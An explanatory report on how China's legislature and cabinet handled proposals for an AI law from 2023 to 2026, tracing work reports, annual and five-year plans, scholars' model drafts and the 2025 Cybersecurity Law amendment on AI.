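# China's Legislature and Research on AI Legislation: The Standing Committee's Work Reports, 2024–2026

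## How a Chinese law gets onto the agenda

The National People's Congress (NPC) is China's national legislature. Its nearly 2,900 members, called deputies, meet for about a week each March. A smaller permanent body, the NPC Standing Committee, passes most national laws between those meetings. Every March its chairman, Zhao Leji, reports to the deputies on the past year and names the laws the committee plans to work on next. In 2025 and 2026 he also promised research on legislation for artificial intelligence (AI). How much that promise matters depends on how a Chinese bill normally moves from a legislative plan to a vote.

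### The institutions

The Standing Committee has more time to meet than the full NPC. In *Year in Review*, a survey of 2025 for the website NPC Observer, Changhao counted six committee sessions totaling 24 days, compared with one week for the NPC. Zhao (2026) reported in *全国人民代表大会常务委员会工作报告*, the Chinese text of that year's work report as deputies received it, that the committee had reviewed 40 drafts since the previous March and passed 24, including six new laws and 14 revisions of existing ones. The Council of Chairpersons, a smaller group within the committee made up of the chairman, the vice-chairpersons and the secretary-general, sets the dates of each session and proposes its agenda.

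Ministries under the State Council, China's cabinet, draft many of the bills that the Standing Committee reviews, but other bodies draft bills too. At the session that opened on 2 November 2026, the State Council submitted a revision of the tax collection law, the Council of Chairpersons submitted an amendment to the criminal procedure law, and the NPC's environment committee submitted a revision of the renewable energy law, according to Xinhua's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议在京举行* (2026). NPC bodies led the work on 15 of the 40 drafts that Zhao counted.

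Deputies can propose bills too, either as a delegation or in groups of at least 30. They put forward 268 legislative proposals in March 2025. A year later, Zhao counted 49 that concerned bills the committee had since passed or taken up, and 121 that concerned projects on a five-year or annual plan. The other 98 were in neither group.

The Communist Party stands above all of these bodies. The NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for the year, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), commits the committee to carrying out the five-year plan that the Party's central leadership approved, adding projects as Party decisions require, and seeking instructions on major problems that come up in drafting. The Party can also initiate a law itself. According to Securities Times' *金融法草案首次审议，金融法治建设迈出关键一步*, a Party plenum called for a finance law in July 2024, the Ministry of Justice and the financial regulators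 published a draft in March 2026, and the Standing Committee first reviewed it that June.

### What needs a law

In China, a "law" (法律) is a statute that the NPC or its Standing Committee has passed. China had 308 laws in March 2026. Laws rank above the State Council's administrative regulations, followed by the rules that individual ministries issue and then many lesser official documents. A regulation may not contradict a law, and a ministry's rules may not contradict either. Ministries also cannot reduce people's rights or add to their duties unless a law or a State Council measure provides a basis for doing so.

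*Previewing the NPC Standing Committee's 2024 Legislative and Oversight Agenda* (Changhao, 2024) sets out the ten areas that Article 11 of the Legislation Law reserves for the legislature. They include state sovereignty, crimes and punishments, restrictions on physical liberty, basic taxation, the expropriation of private property, the basic systems of civil law, and the basic economic and financial systems. A new crime or tax therefore needs a law. But the State Council can usually use a regulation to make companies register a product and to fine those that don't, so a field can have many binding rules without a law of its own. Changhao describes the State Council's process as more secretive than the legislature's.

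In March 2026, the NPC slightly narrowed the State Council's lawmaking power by revoking a 1985 delegation that had let the council make economic rules in the legislature's place, according to NPC Observer's *Chinese Legislature Revokes Landmark 1985 Delegation of Economic Lawmaking Power* (2026).

### The four documents

| Document | Who writes it | Who approves it | When it appears | How far it binds |
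|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year legislative plan | The Standing Committee | The Party's central leadership | Early in each five-year term; the present one covers 2023 to 2028 | Strong political backing, but few dates, and the committee can add projects |
| Work report | The Standing Committee; the chairman delivers it | The full NPC, by vote | March | A statement of priorities for the year |
| Standing Committee's annual plan | The Standing Committee | The Council of Chairpersons | Late April or early May | A working schedule, which bills can miss or bypass |
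| State Council's annual plan | The Ministry of Justice, for the State Council | The Party's central leadership and the State Council | Spring | Tells ministries what to draft; cannot oblige the Standing Committee to pass anything |

The Standing Committee discusses a draft of the work report in late February, Zhao reads the report out in March, and the deputies debate it and vote on the last day of their session. The deputies' copy carries a notice that the text Xinhua publishes afterwards is the authoritative one. The cover of the English version (Zhao, 2026, *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*) also refers readers to Xinhua for the official Chinese text. Changhao notes that the deputies' copy also has appendices, which the final public version never includes.

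Changhao treats the report's list of bills as only a preview of the annual plan, which comes out weeks later and contains more. The Council of Chairpersons approved the 2026 plan in principle on 24 December 2025, so Zhao had a provisional schedule to draw on when he spoke on 9 March. The council revised the plan on 20 April. The revised plan lists 31 of the 32 bills Zhao named for review that year. It lists the other, a revision of the maritime litigation law, only as a "backup project", which the committee will review if a draft is ready. The plan also includes 21 other backup bills that Zhao did not mention.

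Being named in the March report is still a fairly good sign that a bill will pass. *Chinese Legislature's Preliminary Agenda for 2025* (Changhao, 2025) lists the 34 bills in Zhao's report of that year. According to the committee's later records, 19 of them had passed by the end of December 2025, and the full NPC passed three more in March 2026. Of the remaining 12, one, a revision of the state compensation law, had been moved to backup status by the next plan.

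The annual plan does not fully determine what the committee takes up. A catch-all clause lets it consider unlisted bills that Party policy calls for, in areas such as national security and defence. Xinhua's *China passes healthcare security law, appoints civil affairs minister* (2026) reports a revised National Defense Mobilization Law from the August session, though the plan does not list it. The same session amended the law on lawyers, which had been only a backup project in April. NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) attributes the timing to a trial scheme for Hong Kong and Macao lawyers that was about to expire, and says the amendment was probably narrower than the full revision the State Council had planned.

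The State Council's plan lists bills to send to the Standing Committee and regulations that the cabinet can finish alone. The law firm ADVANT Nctm found in *China's 2026 legislative work plan* (2026) that four of the 16 bills and seven of the 30 regulations in the 2025 plan had carried over into 2026. (The firm attributes the 2025 plan to the Standing Committee, but the contents are the State Council's.) The cabinet had also issued several regulations that were not in the plan, including the one that created a visa for young foreign scientists and engineers. The firm attributes the delays to the harder policy questions that the remaining bills tend to raise, and gives the example of the road traffic law, which is still written as if every car had a human driver.

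### From research to adoption

The plans and reports use a small set of terms for how far along a law is. From the weakest commitment to the strongest, they are:

1. Research (立法研究). Officials and scholars study whether the country needs a law and what might go in it. No draft has to follow, and nobody has a deadline.
2. Backup project (预备审议项目). The Standing Committee's plan tells the responsible bodies to get on with research and drafting, and leaves the timing of any review open. Changhao's reading is that most such projects will not reach the committee in the year in question. The 2026 plan has 22 named bills in this group, plus a few subject areas without a bill title, AI among them.
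3. Initial review (初次审议). The committee expects a draft during the year and means to debate it for the first time. The 2026 plan has 19 of these.
4. Continued review (继续审议). The committee has already debated the draft at least once, or has it pending, and means to take it further. There were 15 in the 2026 plan, three of which had passed by the time the plan came out.
5. Adoption. The committee, or occasionally the full NPC, votes the bill into law.

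A bill normally goes through three reviews before a vote. The Legislation Law allows two, or even one, in simpler cases, the legal scholar Xiao Jing told the Securities Times. A bill that is still contested after the third review can be reviewed again. In the year to March 2026, all six new laws took three reviews, while eight of the 14 revisions needed only two.

A bill can also stall or lapse before it becomes law. Until an amendment in March 2023, a bill lapsed if the legislature took no action on it for two years after a review. The leadership can now keep such a bill from lapsing. Zhao's 2024 report named a law on enforcing civil judgments, and the committee already had a draft of it, but his 2025 and 2026 lists omit it.

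### A quick bill and a slow one

The private sector promotion law went through the process about as it should. The law promises private companies equal treatment and fair competition, and it covers matters such as market access and the protection of their rights. Chairman Zhao named it in March 2024, before the committee had received a draft. A session preview on NPC Observer's *Fisheries Law* page lists it on the agenda for the December 2024 session, and it had been through two reviews by March 2025. The committee adopted it that April at its third review, 13 months after Zhao first mentioned it and only about four months after the first debate.

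The financial stability law, which deals with preventing and containing financial crises, had a head start of more than two years but has still not passed. China's central bank published a draft in April 2022, according to Caixin's *New Law to Give Communist Party Bigger Say* (2024), and the Standing Committee reviewed the bill that December. In early 2023, the Party reorganised financial regulation and replaced the State Council's financial stability committee with a commission of its own. This delayed the bill, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's forthcoming Financial Stability Law*. The Standing Committee took up a second draft, which gave the Party a larger role, in June 2024.

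Zhao had named the financial stability bill that March, and he named it again in 2025. Changhao then listed it among five bills that had already had two reviews and would "most certainly" pass within the year. The forecast was reasonable, and the other four bills did pass, but this one did not.

Part of the trouble seems to be that the newer finance law took over some of the financial stability bill's content. By spring 2026, some speculated that the older bill would be shelved. A spokesperson for the legislature said in April that both laws were planned for the year, according to Caixin's *China to Advance Dual Financial Laws This Year* (2026). Zhao had already named both in March, and the annual plan listed the financial stability law for continued review. NPC Observer expected the draft to come up in late June, according to its *NPC Calendar* (2026).

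The finance law had its first review in June and its second in November. The older financial stability law was not among the laws the committee adopted in August, and it was not on the November agenda that Xinhua reported. People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists the laws passed when the November session closed on the 6th, and the financial stability law is not among them. The committee usually meets once more in late December, so adoption in 2026 is still possible, but the bill's last known review was more than two years ago, and its future depends on the leadership's willingness to continue with it.

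This bill has a published text, the chairman has mentioned it three times, and the Party cares about its subject. A subject that he has only promised to research is at a much earlier stage. The committee has no draft to debate, so no two-year limit requires it to decide.

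## 2023–2024: The cabinet plans an AI law and the work report does not mention it

The State Council put an AI law on its annual plan in June 2023 and again in May 2024. Neither the Standing Committee's five-year plan nor its annual plan for 2024 named the bill. The State Council's listing was far from a commitment to pass the law soon, although some news reports took it to mean that China was about to do so.

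### The cabinet's entry

The State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), the project list for the first of these plans, sorts bills into two groups. The first has 17 bills that the cabinet "intends to submit" (拟提请) to the Standing Committee. Each has a named drafter, such as the Ministry of Education for the law on academic degrees. The second has 34 bills that the cabinet will "prepare to submit" (预备提请). The 25th, between a radio and television law and a law on pharmacists, is 人工智能法草案, "draft artificial intelligence law". None of the 34 has a listed drafter or date.

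Every bill on the list has "draft" (草案) in its title, so the word does not show that anyone had written a draft of the AI law.

According to Zhao's March 2024 report to the deputies, the Standing Committee had debated ten of the 17 bills in the first group. Zhao mentioned no debate on any of the 34 in the second, although Changhao notes that the cabinet had already submitted two of them, on accounting and statistics.

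Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) missed the difference and reported that a draft "will be submitted" to the Standing Committee that year. Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) was closer to the plan's text, describing the entry as preparing a draft for review. The State Council's English summary (2023) covers the 17 bills in the first group and does not mention AI.

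The 2024 plan came out on 9 May. Wininger (2024), in *China's State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan*, counted 21 bills for submission and 30 regulations to write or revise. The AI law was again only "a preparatory project", according to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The revision of the unfair competition law, listed near the AI law in the 2023 plan, had got further and now had the market regulator as its drafter.

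The earlier misreading recurs in *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), where the law firm Akin Gump wrote that the cabinet "will submit" the draft for review in 2024. The State Council's official English summary, *China to step up legislation for 2024* (2024), leaves out AI, as the previous year's summary did.

The government does not appear to have published a draft of this law. Akin Gump wrote in April 2024 that the text was not public, and the next year's list, the State Council's *《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2025), does not include the bill.

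### The five-year plan leaves the bill out

On 7 September 2023, three months after the cabinet's first entry, the Standing Committee released its legislative plan for the term ending in 2028. NPC Observer (2023) translated it in full. The plan lists 130 bills, none of which is an AI law. Category I has 79 bills that the committee expects to receive during the term, and Category II has 51 that need more work first.

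The AI law is the only bill in the cabinet's "prepare to submit" sentence that is missing from the five-year plan. The other 33 are all there, a few of them under a changed title or as an add-on to a related bill. The omission was probably not an oversight, but the plan gives no reason for it.

AI does appear once, in a general clause after the Category I list that covers bills the plan does not name. If carrying out Party decisions requires the legislature to make, change, repeal or interpret a law, the committee will schedule a review "at the appropriate time". The fields listed as examples include national defence, national security, and "推进科技创新和人工智能健康发展", which NPC Observer translates as advancing "scientific and technological innovation and the healthy development of artificial intelligence".

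The committee could therefore take up an AI bill without revising its plan. But the clause does not require anyone to write one, and it makes the matter depend on a decision by the Party.

Category III of the plan is for subjects that need more study before anyone can say which laws to write. It includes data ownership, internet governance, climate change and new forms of employment, but not AI. Some of the bills named in the plan cover related subjects, though none is a general AI law. The committee planned to revise the Cybersecurity Law, and Category II includes laws on telecommunications, the digital economy and cybercrime.

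The clause is the earliest use of "healthy development of artificial intelligence" in the legislative plans of 2023 and 2024; the cabinet's June list gives only the bill's title. The drafters may well have taken the wording from earlier Party language. "Healthy development" is a stock phrase, which Zhao also applied to charity in his 2024 report, and it does not show whether a future law would mostly promote or restrict AI.

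### The work report of March 2024

Zhao delivered the report on 8 March and the deputies approved it on 11 March, according to Xinhua's *Report on work of NPC Standing Committee* (2024), which released the full text three days later. The part on legislation for the coming year names 38 laws, 16 of them new and 22 for revision:

| Purpose | New laws | Laws to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Environmental code | None |
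| Political institutions | None | Deputies; oversight by standing committees; supervision of officials; urban residents' committees |
| Economy and reform | Financial stability; rural collectives; value-added tax; private sector promotion | Mineral resources; bankruptcy; unfair competition; accounting; public bidding; statistics; civil aviation |
| Science, education and culture | Preschool education; academic degrees | Popularization of science; cultural heritage; standard Chinese language |
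| Welfare and social order | Enforcement of civil judgments; legal education; public health emergencies; social assistance | Arbitration; prisons; public security penalties; infectious diseases |
| National security | Emergency management; energy; atomic energy; hazardous chemicals | National defence education; cybersecurity |
| Foreign affairs | Tariffs | Frontier health and quarantine; money laundering |

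None of the 38 is an AI law. The closest are probably the revisions to the laws on cybersecurity and the popularization of science, and Zhao gave only their titles.

The English text is a translation of the deputies' copy and differs in places from the approved Chinese version. The English text lists 14 legislative projects raised in deputies' proposals that had passed or gone to the committee for review, while the approved text in the Standing Committee's gazette lists 16. Like the English text, the approved report does not mention AI (人工智能) anywhere, either in the tasks for 2024 or in the account of the year before.

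The report is connected to AI legislation only indirectly, through Zhao's promise to carry out the five-year plan, which contains the clause on AI. Its reference to legislation in "emerging areas" (新兴领域) is in the account of the past year, and the research it promises is on the legal system and how lawmaking works rather than on AI.

I would not read hostility into the silence, one might say, and the Standing Committee's annual plan bears that out.

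The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2024年度立法工作计划* (2024) schedules 39 bills for review, none of them an AI law. Two of the 39 had passed by the end of the March session, and Zhao's report names the other 37. The report's 38th bill, the social assistance law, is the only one of the plan's backup projects that it mentions.

### What the annual plan asked for

The Council of Chairpersons approved the 2024 plan in principle in December 2023 and revised it on 16 April. The committee published it on 8 May, one day before the cabinet's plan came out.

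AI comes at the end of the backup section, after the named bills. NPC Observer (2024) translates the passage as calling for research on a comprehensive finance law and on "legislative projects" in three areas: the fiscal and tax system, cyber governance, and the healthy development of AI. The Chinese text tells the "relevant parties" to press ahead with drafting as well as research (抓紧开展调研和起草工作), and says the committee will arrange a review as circumstances allow (视情安排审议).

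This is a stronger instruction than the one in the five-year plan, because officials were to start work without waiting for another Party decision. But it does not specify which officials or what they were to produce. "Legislative projects" could mean one comprehensive AI law, several narrow ones, or amendments to existing laws.

Within two days of each other, the cabinet listed an AI bill by title and the Standing Committee named AI only as a field in which there might be bills. The committee had given more definite places to other items from the cabinet's 2023 list. Seven of the 34 were now scheduled for a first review, and 15 more were backup projects with their own titles.

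A law listed in that last sentence of the backup section can still advance, as the finance law did. It had no formal title there in 2024 either, but the cabinet's 2025 list named four agencies to draft it, and the Standing Committee has since begun to debate it.

### Two drafts by scholars

Academics did publish full drafts of an AI law in these years, and it is easy to mistake them for the government's.

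A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, led the first. The group, which was studying how China reviews the ethics of AI, released version 1.0 of a "model law" in August 2023, two months after the cabinet's first entry. The editor's note to DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), an English translation that Concordia AI organised, calls it an "unofficial scholars' draft". Version 2.0 followed on 16 April 2024, at a conference that the academy hosted with the Internet Society of China and several universities. According to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024), the new version added detail on open-source AI and intellectual property.

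Version 2.0 relies mainly on a "negative list" of AI activities that need a licence. Anyone whose activity is not on the list only has to register it. Akin Gump explains the split as a way to spare companies heavy compliance costs that might discourage them from investing in AI. A short list would leave most developers with little more than paperwork, but a long one would let regulators block much of the industry by refusing licences.

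Seven law schools, with support from other universities, wrote the second draft. They published it on 16 March 2024, five days after the NPC session closed, and offered it to the legislature for consideration. Akin Gump's *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024) called the timeline for an actual law uncertain because the legal issues were complex. It also cited an official who said the government was studying ethics and safety in fields like AI.

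Neither group of scholars could introduce a bill. A professor's text becomes a bill only if deputies or an authorized state body submits it. The negative list was therefore a proposal to the government and is weak evidence of what the cabinet's drafters intended.

### A cautious view from inside the legislature

A speech Wang Hongyu gave in Beijing on 11 July 2024 is a better guide. Wang headed the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, the Standing Committee's legal staff. Geopolitechs, whose author recorded and transcribed the speech, argues that Wang would have needed the commission's approval to give it, and treats it as the fullest official explanation yet of how China might legislate on AI.

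Wang acknowledged risks, including unclear liability and threats to personal data, but he warned against exaggerating them. He argued that too much concern for safety could hold the technology back and make China lose its place in the competition with other major powers. He said that "not developing" was the greatest insecurity (不发展就是最大的不安全). He cited Britain's "Red Flag Act" of 1865, which required someone to walk in front of each self-propelled vehicle with a red flag, as an example of how a law can hurt a young industry.

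He proposed starting with the smallest changes. Officials and courts should first try to settle problems by interpreting existing law, such as whether it allows developers to train large models on copyrighted work. For particular uses, local governments or the State Council could write rules, as they had for connected vehicles. If an urgent problem remained, the legislature could amend a law or pass a short, narrow one.

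Wang did not rule out a general AI law, but he wanted it to cover only basic questions common to the whole field and to fit with the existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. He argued that risk categories and qualification requirements differ from one use of AI to another. The academy's model law, by contrast, would put a licensing scheme into the general statute.

The speech helps explain the vague wording of the Standing Committee's plan. If Wang's office expected to proceed through interpretation, local rules and small amendments, it had little reason to commit to a single bill. Geopolitechs concluded that China would not enact an AI law for at least two or three years, and China has not enacted one so far.

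## 2025: The work report promises research as the planned law drops out

Zhao left AI out of his 2024 report but included it in the next one, which he read to the deputies on 8 March 2025. Two months later, the State Council published an annual plan that no longer listed a draft AI law. Neither the Standing Committee nor the State Council explained its change.

### One sentence after 34 bills

Zhao ended his list of bills for the year by promising to "intensify research on legislation in emerging sectors such as artificial intelligence". The other sectors he named were the digital economy, big data, autonomous driving, aerospace and the "low-altitude economy", which means drones and other craft that fly below 1,000 meters. The wording comes from the official English translation, which Changhao (2025) reprinted with light edits in *March 2025*. In Chinese, the key terms are 立法研究 (research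 on legislation) and 新兴领域 (emerging sectors).

The plans for the 34 bills were firmer. Zhao gave the title of each, 15 of them new laws and 19 revisions, and the committee already had drafts of almost half. None of the six emerging sectors had its own bill, but some of the revisions overlapped with them. For example, the revised road traffic law was to include provisions on intelligent driving, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service.

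Cao (2025) reported the promise accurately for China Daily in *Lawmakers to focus on AI, other emerging fields*, but the headline gives rather a lot of weight to one sentence. The deputies approved the whole report on 11 March by 2,875 votes to 5, with 4 abstentions, according to NPC Observer. They did not vote separately on the AI passage.

The work had also gone further than the word "research" suggests. Just before the session opened, *February 2025* (Changhao, 2025) summarized the NPC committees' year-end reports. According to these reports, the legislature's finance and economics committee had set up a drafting team with 18 other agencies for a law to promote the digital economy, and the team had been at work since May 2024. The Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the drafting of an AI law and already had a "framework draft".

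The framework draft is the best evidence that the government had started writing its AI bill. How much the draft contained is unclear, since a framework could be anything from a list of chapter headings to most of a statute. Zhao still promised only research, so his wording is a poor guide to how much drafting had been done. It mainly shows that the Standing Committee was not ready to schedule a debate.

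### The cabinet drops the title

The Council of Chairpersons approved the NPC Standing Committee's *2025 NPCSC Legislative Plan* (2025) in principle in December 2024, three months before Zhao spoke, and revised it on 18 April. The plan schedules 37 bills for review and lists 22 more as backup projects. It then includes nearly the same sentence as the year before on "人工智能健康发展等方面的立法项目" (legislative projects in areas such as the healthy development of AI).

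Like the 2024 plan, the plan called for drafting as well as research, whereas Zhao had promised only research. It still did not name a law or a drafter. The finance law, which the 2024 plan had mentioned in the same sentence as AI, had moved up to the list of bills for a first review.

The bigger change was in the State Council's plan, dated 4 May and published in the middle of the month. It listed 16 bills that the council intended to submit to the Standing Committee and another 25 that it would "prepare to submit". The draft AI law (人工智能法草案) is in neither group. Instead, a paragraph on science, education and culture ends with the sentence "推进人工智能健康发展立法工作" ("advance legislative work on the healthy development of artificial intelligence"). The annex, which lists the drafters of the main bills, has no entry for AI.

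The general wording replaced the bill, which on paper was a demotion. Listing a bill by title commits the cabinet to sending a statute to the legislature. "Legislative work" could also mean a State Council regulation or amendments to several existing laws.

The omission does not necessarily mean the law was cancelled. Under the plan, departments are to keep studying unlisted projects, so the science ministry had no obvious reason to abandon its framework draft. Other bills, such as the law on pharmacists, are also missing from the 2025 list. The published text is also marked as abridged (本文有删减) at the top, so any omission is slightly weaker evidence.

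The change may also have been made partly for consistency, because both plans now used the Standing Committee's phrase. The cabinet's next plan instead referred to "comprehensive legislation", as National Law Review (2026) reported.

### Five bills from the deputies

Some deputies still wanted a statute. In 2024, Fang Yan and others had proposed an AI law that would strengthen the protection of state secrets and prevent espionage that uses AI. Changhao reports that the NPC's Education, Science, Culture and Public Health Committee, which handled the bill, answered that it was doing its own research and would urge the responsible bodies to draft faster. The committee also described AI legislation as a "research project" in the five-year plan, but the plan mentions AI only in its general clause on Party decisions.

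At the March 2025 session, deputies submitted five more bills for an AI law. An appendix to Zhao's 2026 report sorts the year's bills by outcome and lists these five among 121 bills on 50 projects that were already in a five-year or annual plan. Only four of those projects attracted more bills than AI did: the protection of overseas Chinese, criminal procedure, the criminal law and road traffic.

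The same committee handled the five bills and reported back in December 2025. The appendix lists them as a single project, "make an artificial intelligence law", with a note that some deputies had called it an AI "management law" (人工智能管理法) or an AI "regulation law" (人工智能规范法).

The classification is generous, because the five bills belong in the group only if a reference to AI's healthy development counts as a plan for an AI law. By the time the appendix came out, the cabinet had removed the AI law from its list, and the Standing Committee's plan had never contained one. A deputy who looked up the result would learn that the idea was on the agenda, but not who was drafting the law or when to expect it. Changhao left the AI law out of his selection in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* because the committee had no meaningful news about it.

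### Why the law lost its place

Officials have mostly talked about AI legislation in general terms. Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told Global Times (2026) that it was a global problem and a new challenge for China, and that lawmakers had to balance regulating and safeguarding (规范与保障). In the same week of March 2026, Justice Minister He Rong spoke of encouraging innovation through better laws while guarding against risks, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). Her ministry compiles the cabinet's plan, but her reported remarks do not address the missing title, and the more specific explanations for it are largely inference.

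One is that AI changes too quickly for a statute. Regulators made a similar argument about drones when deputies proposed a law to promote the low-altitude economy in 2025. They replied that the industry was still moving from trial uses to regulated development, and that no other country had mature experience that China could learn from. They preferred to write rules of various kinds "in areas of urgent practical need", in Changhao's translation.

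Much of this could apply to AI. But AI was already changing fast in June 2023, when the cabinet first listed the bill, so speed does not explain why the bill was listed for two years and then dropped. There was also more foreign experience by 2025 than in 2023, because the European Union had since adopted its AI Act.

There is better evidence that officials did not want to burden the industry. Wang Hongyu, of the Standing Committee's legal staff, had said almost that in July 2024. According to Zhao's report, in April 2025 the Council of Chairpersons chose 23 subjects from the deputies' non-legislative suggestions for priority handling. None was about regulating AI, though one was a campaign to bring AI into manufacturing and make advanced manufacturing "bigger and stronger". That August the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial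 Intelligence+" Initiative*, a policy to push nearly every industry to adopt AI between 2025 and 2035.

It is harder to tell how much competition with the United States mattered. Wang referred to other major powers, presumably including the US, but neither of the 2025 plans connects AI legislation with American competition. The competition argument also works only against a law that restricts companies. China adopted a law to promote private business in April 2025 and was drafting another to promote the digital economy. It could have written a similar law for AI that offered subsidies and access to data instead of requiring licences.

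Supporters of an AI law disagreed widely about its scope. Fang Yan's bill dealt with spies and state secrets, while the model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences was built around licensing. Wang wanted any general law to stay with basic questions. A ministry would have had trouble turning these proposals into one text.

There is less evidence of a dispute over which agency would lead. The science ministry had the lead at the end of 2024, and the published plans don't show that another body replaced it. The digital economy team includes the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the data administration, which would all presumably want a say in an AI law. But the NPC committees sometimes disclose disputes. In 2025 they reported that three bodies supported a law on agricultural insurance while the financial regulator thought it was too early for one. Changhao's account of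 the AI bill mentions no such disagreement. There may have been one, but the reason to suspect it is how Chinese ministries usually behave.

A simpler factor is that the Party had not asked for an AI law. The State Council built its 2025 plan around the tasks set by the July 2024 Party plenum. The plenum called for the finance law by name, and that bill moved ahead within a year. On AI, the plenum asked for a system of safety oversight, which does not require a statute. This explains why the two projects diverged after starting in the same sentence of an earlier plan, but not why the Party leadership chose finance over AI.

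The preference for narrow rules fits the record best. Wang had argued for it in public ten months before the cabinet dropped the title. The cabinet's 2025 plan has traces of the same thinking. It encourages local governments to write "small, quick and nimble" laws (小快灵), and both of the 2025 plans provide for trials, under special legal authorization, in areas where conditions are not yet ripe for legislation. The legislature's later action on AI that year was also a small amendment. Officials probably like this approach in large part because they worry about the industry, so the two explanations support each other.

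Some Chinese legal scholars, including the two groups that had published full drafts, thought the country could move faster. The academy's model law, which DigiChina published in English, addressed some of the objections. It proposed a national AI office to oversee the field, which would have dealt with the question of who was in charge. Its negative list would have let regulators tighten or relax the licensing rules as the technology changed, without a new law each time.

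These were serious answers, but they would not have satisfied Wang, who did not want a general statute to set risk categories. A new office would also need the Party leadership's approval, which scholars cannot give. Not all officials agreed with Wang. The science committee had told deputies that it would press for faster drafting, only months after he had warned against rushing.

### What passed instead

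In October 2025, after two reviews, the Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law. The amendment was one of the 34 bills on Zhao's list, and NPC bodies led the drafting. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

The amendment added an Article 20 on AI, under which the state supports research on the basic theory of AI and on key technologies such as algorithms, and promotes the building of infrastructure such as training data and computing power. The state is also to improve ethical norms for AI and strengthen risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety oversight. The purpose is to "promote the application and healthy development of AI" (促进人工智能应用和健康发展), the phrase from the legislative plans, which is now in a statute. Under a second paragraph, the state supports the use of AI and other new technologies to improve cybersecurity.

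Article 20 places all of these duties on the state and none on companies, and it has no penalty attached. It is in the chapter on support and promotion, and the amendment's new penalties are for breaches of other duties. In his March 2026 report to the deputies, Zhao mentioned legal liability, data security and personal information when he described the amendment, but not AI.

A comprehensive law would have to cover much more than Article 20, which does not define AI or name a regulator. The article does not sort systems by risk or specify which need a licence and which only have to register. It also does not establish whether developers may train models on copyrighted work, or whether the developer, the company that deployed the system or the user is liable when an AI system harms someone. It does give regulators a statutory basis for overseeing AI safety, and ministries could cite it when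 they write more detailed rules.

Most of the binding rules come from those ministries. Since August 2023, interim measures on generative AI have made companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public responsible for the content and for the legality of their training data. Since September 2025, separate rules have required both visible labels and labels hidden in the file's metadata for AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Regulators can revise such measures much faster than the legislature can revise a law, but they cannot use them to create a crime or rewrite the basic rules of civil liability.

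## 2026: Research is promised again and the cabinet speaks of comprehensive legislation

Zhao repeated his promise of research on AI legislation in his speech to the deputies on 9 March 2026. The English text of the report they approved three days later adds a promise to make laws for "new quality productive forces", a Party term for growth through technology. In May, the State Council called for "comprehensive" AI legislation. Neither the State Council nor the Standing Committee put an AI law on its list of bills.

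### A longer sentence in the approved text

The pledge in the Chinese text that deputies received is 加强人工智能等领域立法研究, "strengthen legislative research in AI and other fields". It follows the 32 bills that Zhao named for review. The body of the report mentions AI in only one other place, a list of subjects Chinese lawmakers had discussed at international meetings. By comparison, Bloomberg counted seven uses of the term in that year's government work report, according to Global Times.

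The National People's Congress gave out an English translation of the deputies' text, which has the same short sentence. The sentence is longer in the English translation of the approved report, the version with Zhao's name on the cover. After promising research, the committee undertakes to "push forward lawmaking efforts to foster the development of new quality productive forces".

English wording alone would be poor evidence of a change, because the translators also revised their own phrasing. In the first version, the committee "will enact" a finance law, and in the second it "will formulate" one, although the Chinese verb (制定) can mean either. "Research on legislation" became "legislative research" in the same way. But the approved version also has new material in several unrelated places:

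| Passage on the coming year | Deputies' version | What the approved English version adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Research on legislation | Lawmaking for new quality productive forces |
| The Constitution | Public education and theoretical research | The oath-taking system and events for National Constitution Day |
| Local elections | Making the elections a success | The integrity of the elections and public satisfaction with the results |
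| Foreign relations | Defending sovereignty, security and development interests | Opposing "hegemony and power politics" |

These additions are also missing from the deputies' Chinese text, so the first translators did not simply leave them out. The report's drafters most likely added them during the session, after the deputies had debated the text. The deputies approved the report on 12 March by 2,757 votes to 2, with 3 abstentions, according to Changhao Wei (2026) in *NPC Observer Monthly*. The full text came out on 15 March, according to Xinhua's *China releases full text of NPC Standing Committee work report* (2026). The comparison of translations is strong evidence of what the drafters added, but not proof. Confirming the exact additions requires the approved Chinese text.

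Xi Jinping introduced the term "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力) in 2023. It refers to growth from new technology and higher productivity rather than from more workers and more investment of the same kind. Officials apply it to AI and to fields such as biotechnology, new materials and clean energy. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026) reports a typical use from that February, when Premier Li Qiang told a State Council study session that AI should help foster these forces.

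An AI law could therefore count as lawmaking for new quality productive forces, but so could many other laws, including the revision of the road traffic law already on Zhao's list. The new clause does not name a bill, and the sentence still uses the word "research" for AI. The drafters could have promised an AI law by deleting that word or adding the law's title to the list.

### Compared with 2025

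The 2025 report named five emerging sectors besides AI. In 2026, Zhao named only AI, and the others presumably fall under "other fields".

AI may have become the priority, but the 2026 list of tasks is so compressed, with only 13 Chinese characters on AI legislation, that a shorter list of examples would be expected anyway. The word 等 ("and other") also leaves room for other sectors. Officials were certainly still considering some of the missing sectors, because the justice ministry continued to pair AI with the low-altitude economy in its statements that spring. The legislature also remained interested in emerging fields generally, as Zhao promised more legislation in "key, emerging, and foreign-related areas" at the start of the same passage.

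The Chinese texts of both the 2025 and 2026 reports contain the important term, 立法研究 (legislative research), so the change from "intensify" to "strengthen" in the English translations is insignificant. The science ministry already had a framework draft in the intervening year, but the committee's public commitment was still at the lowest level.

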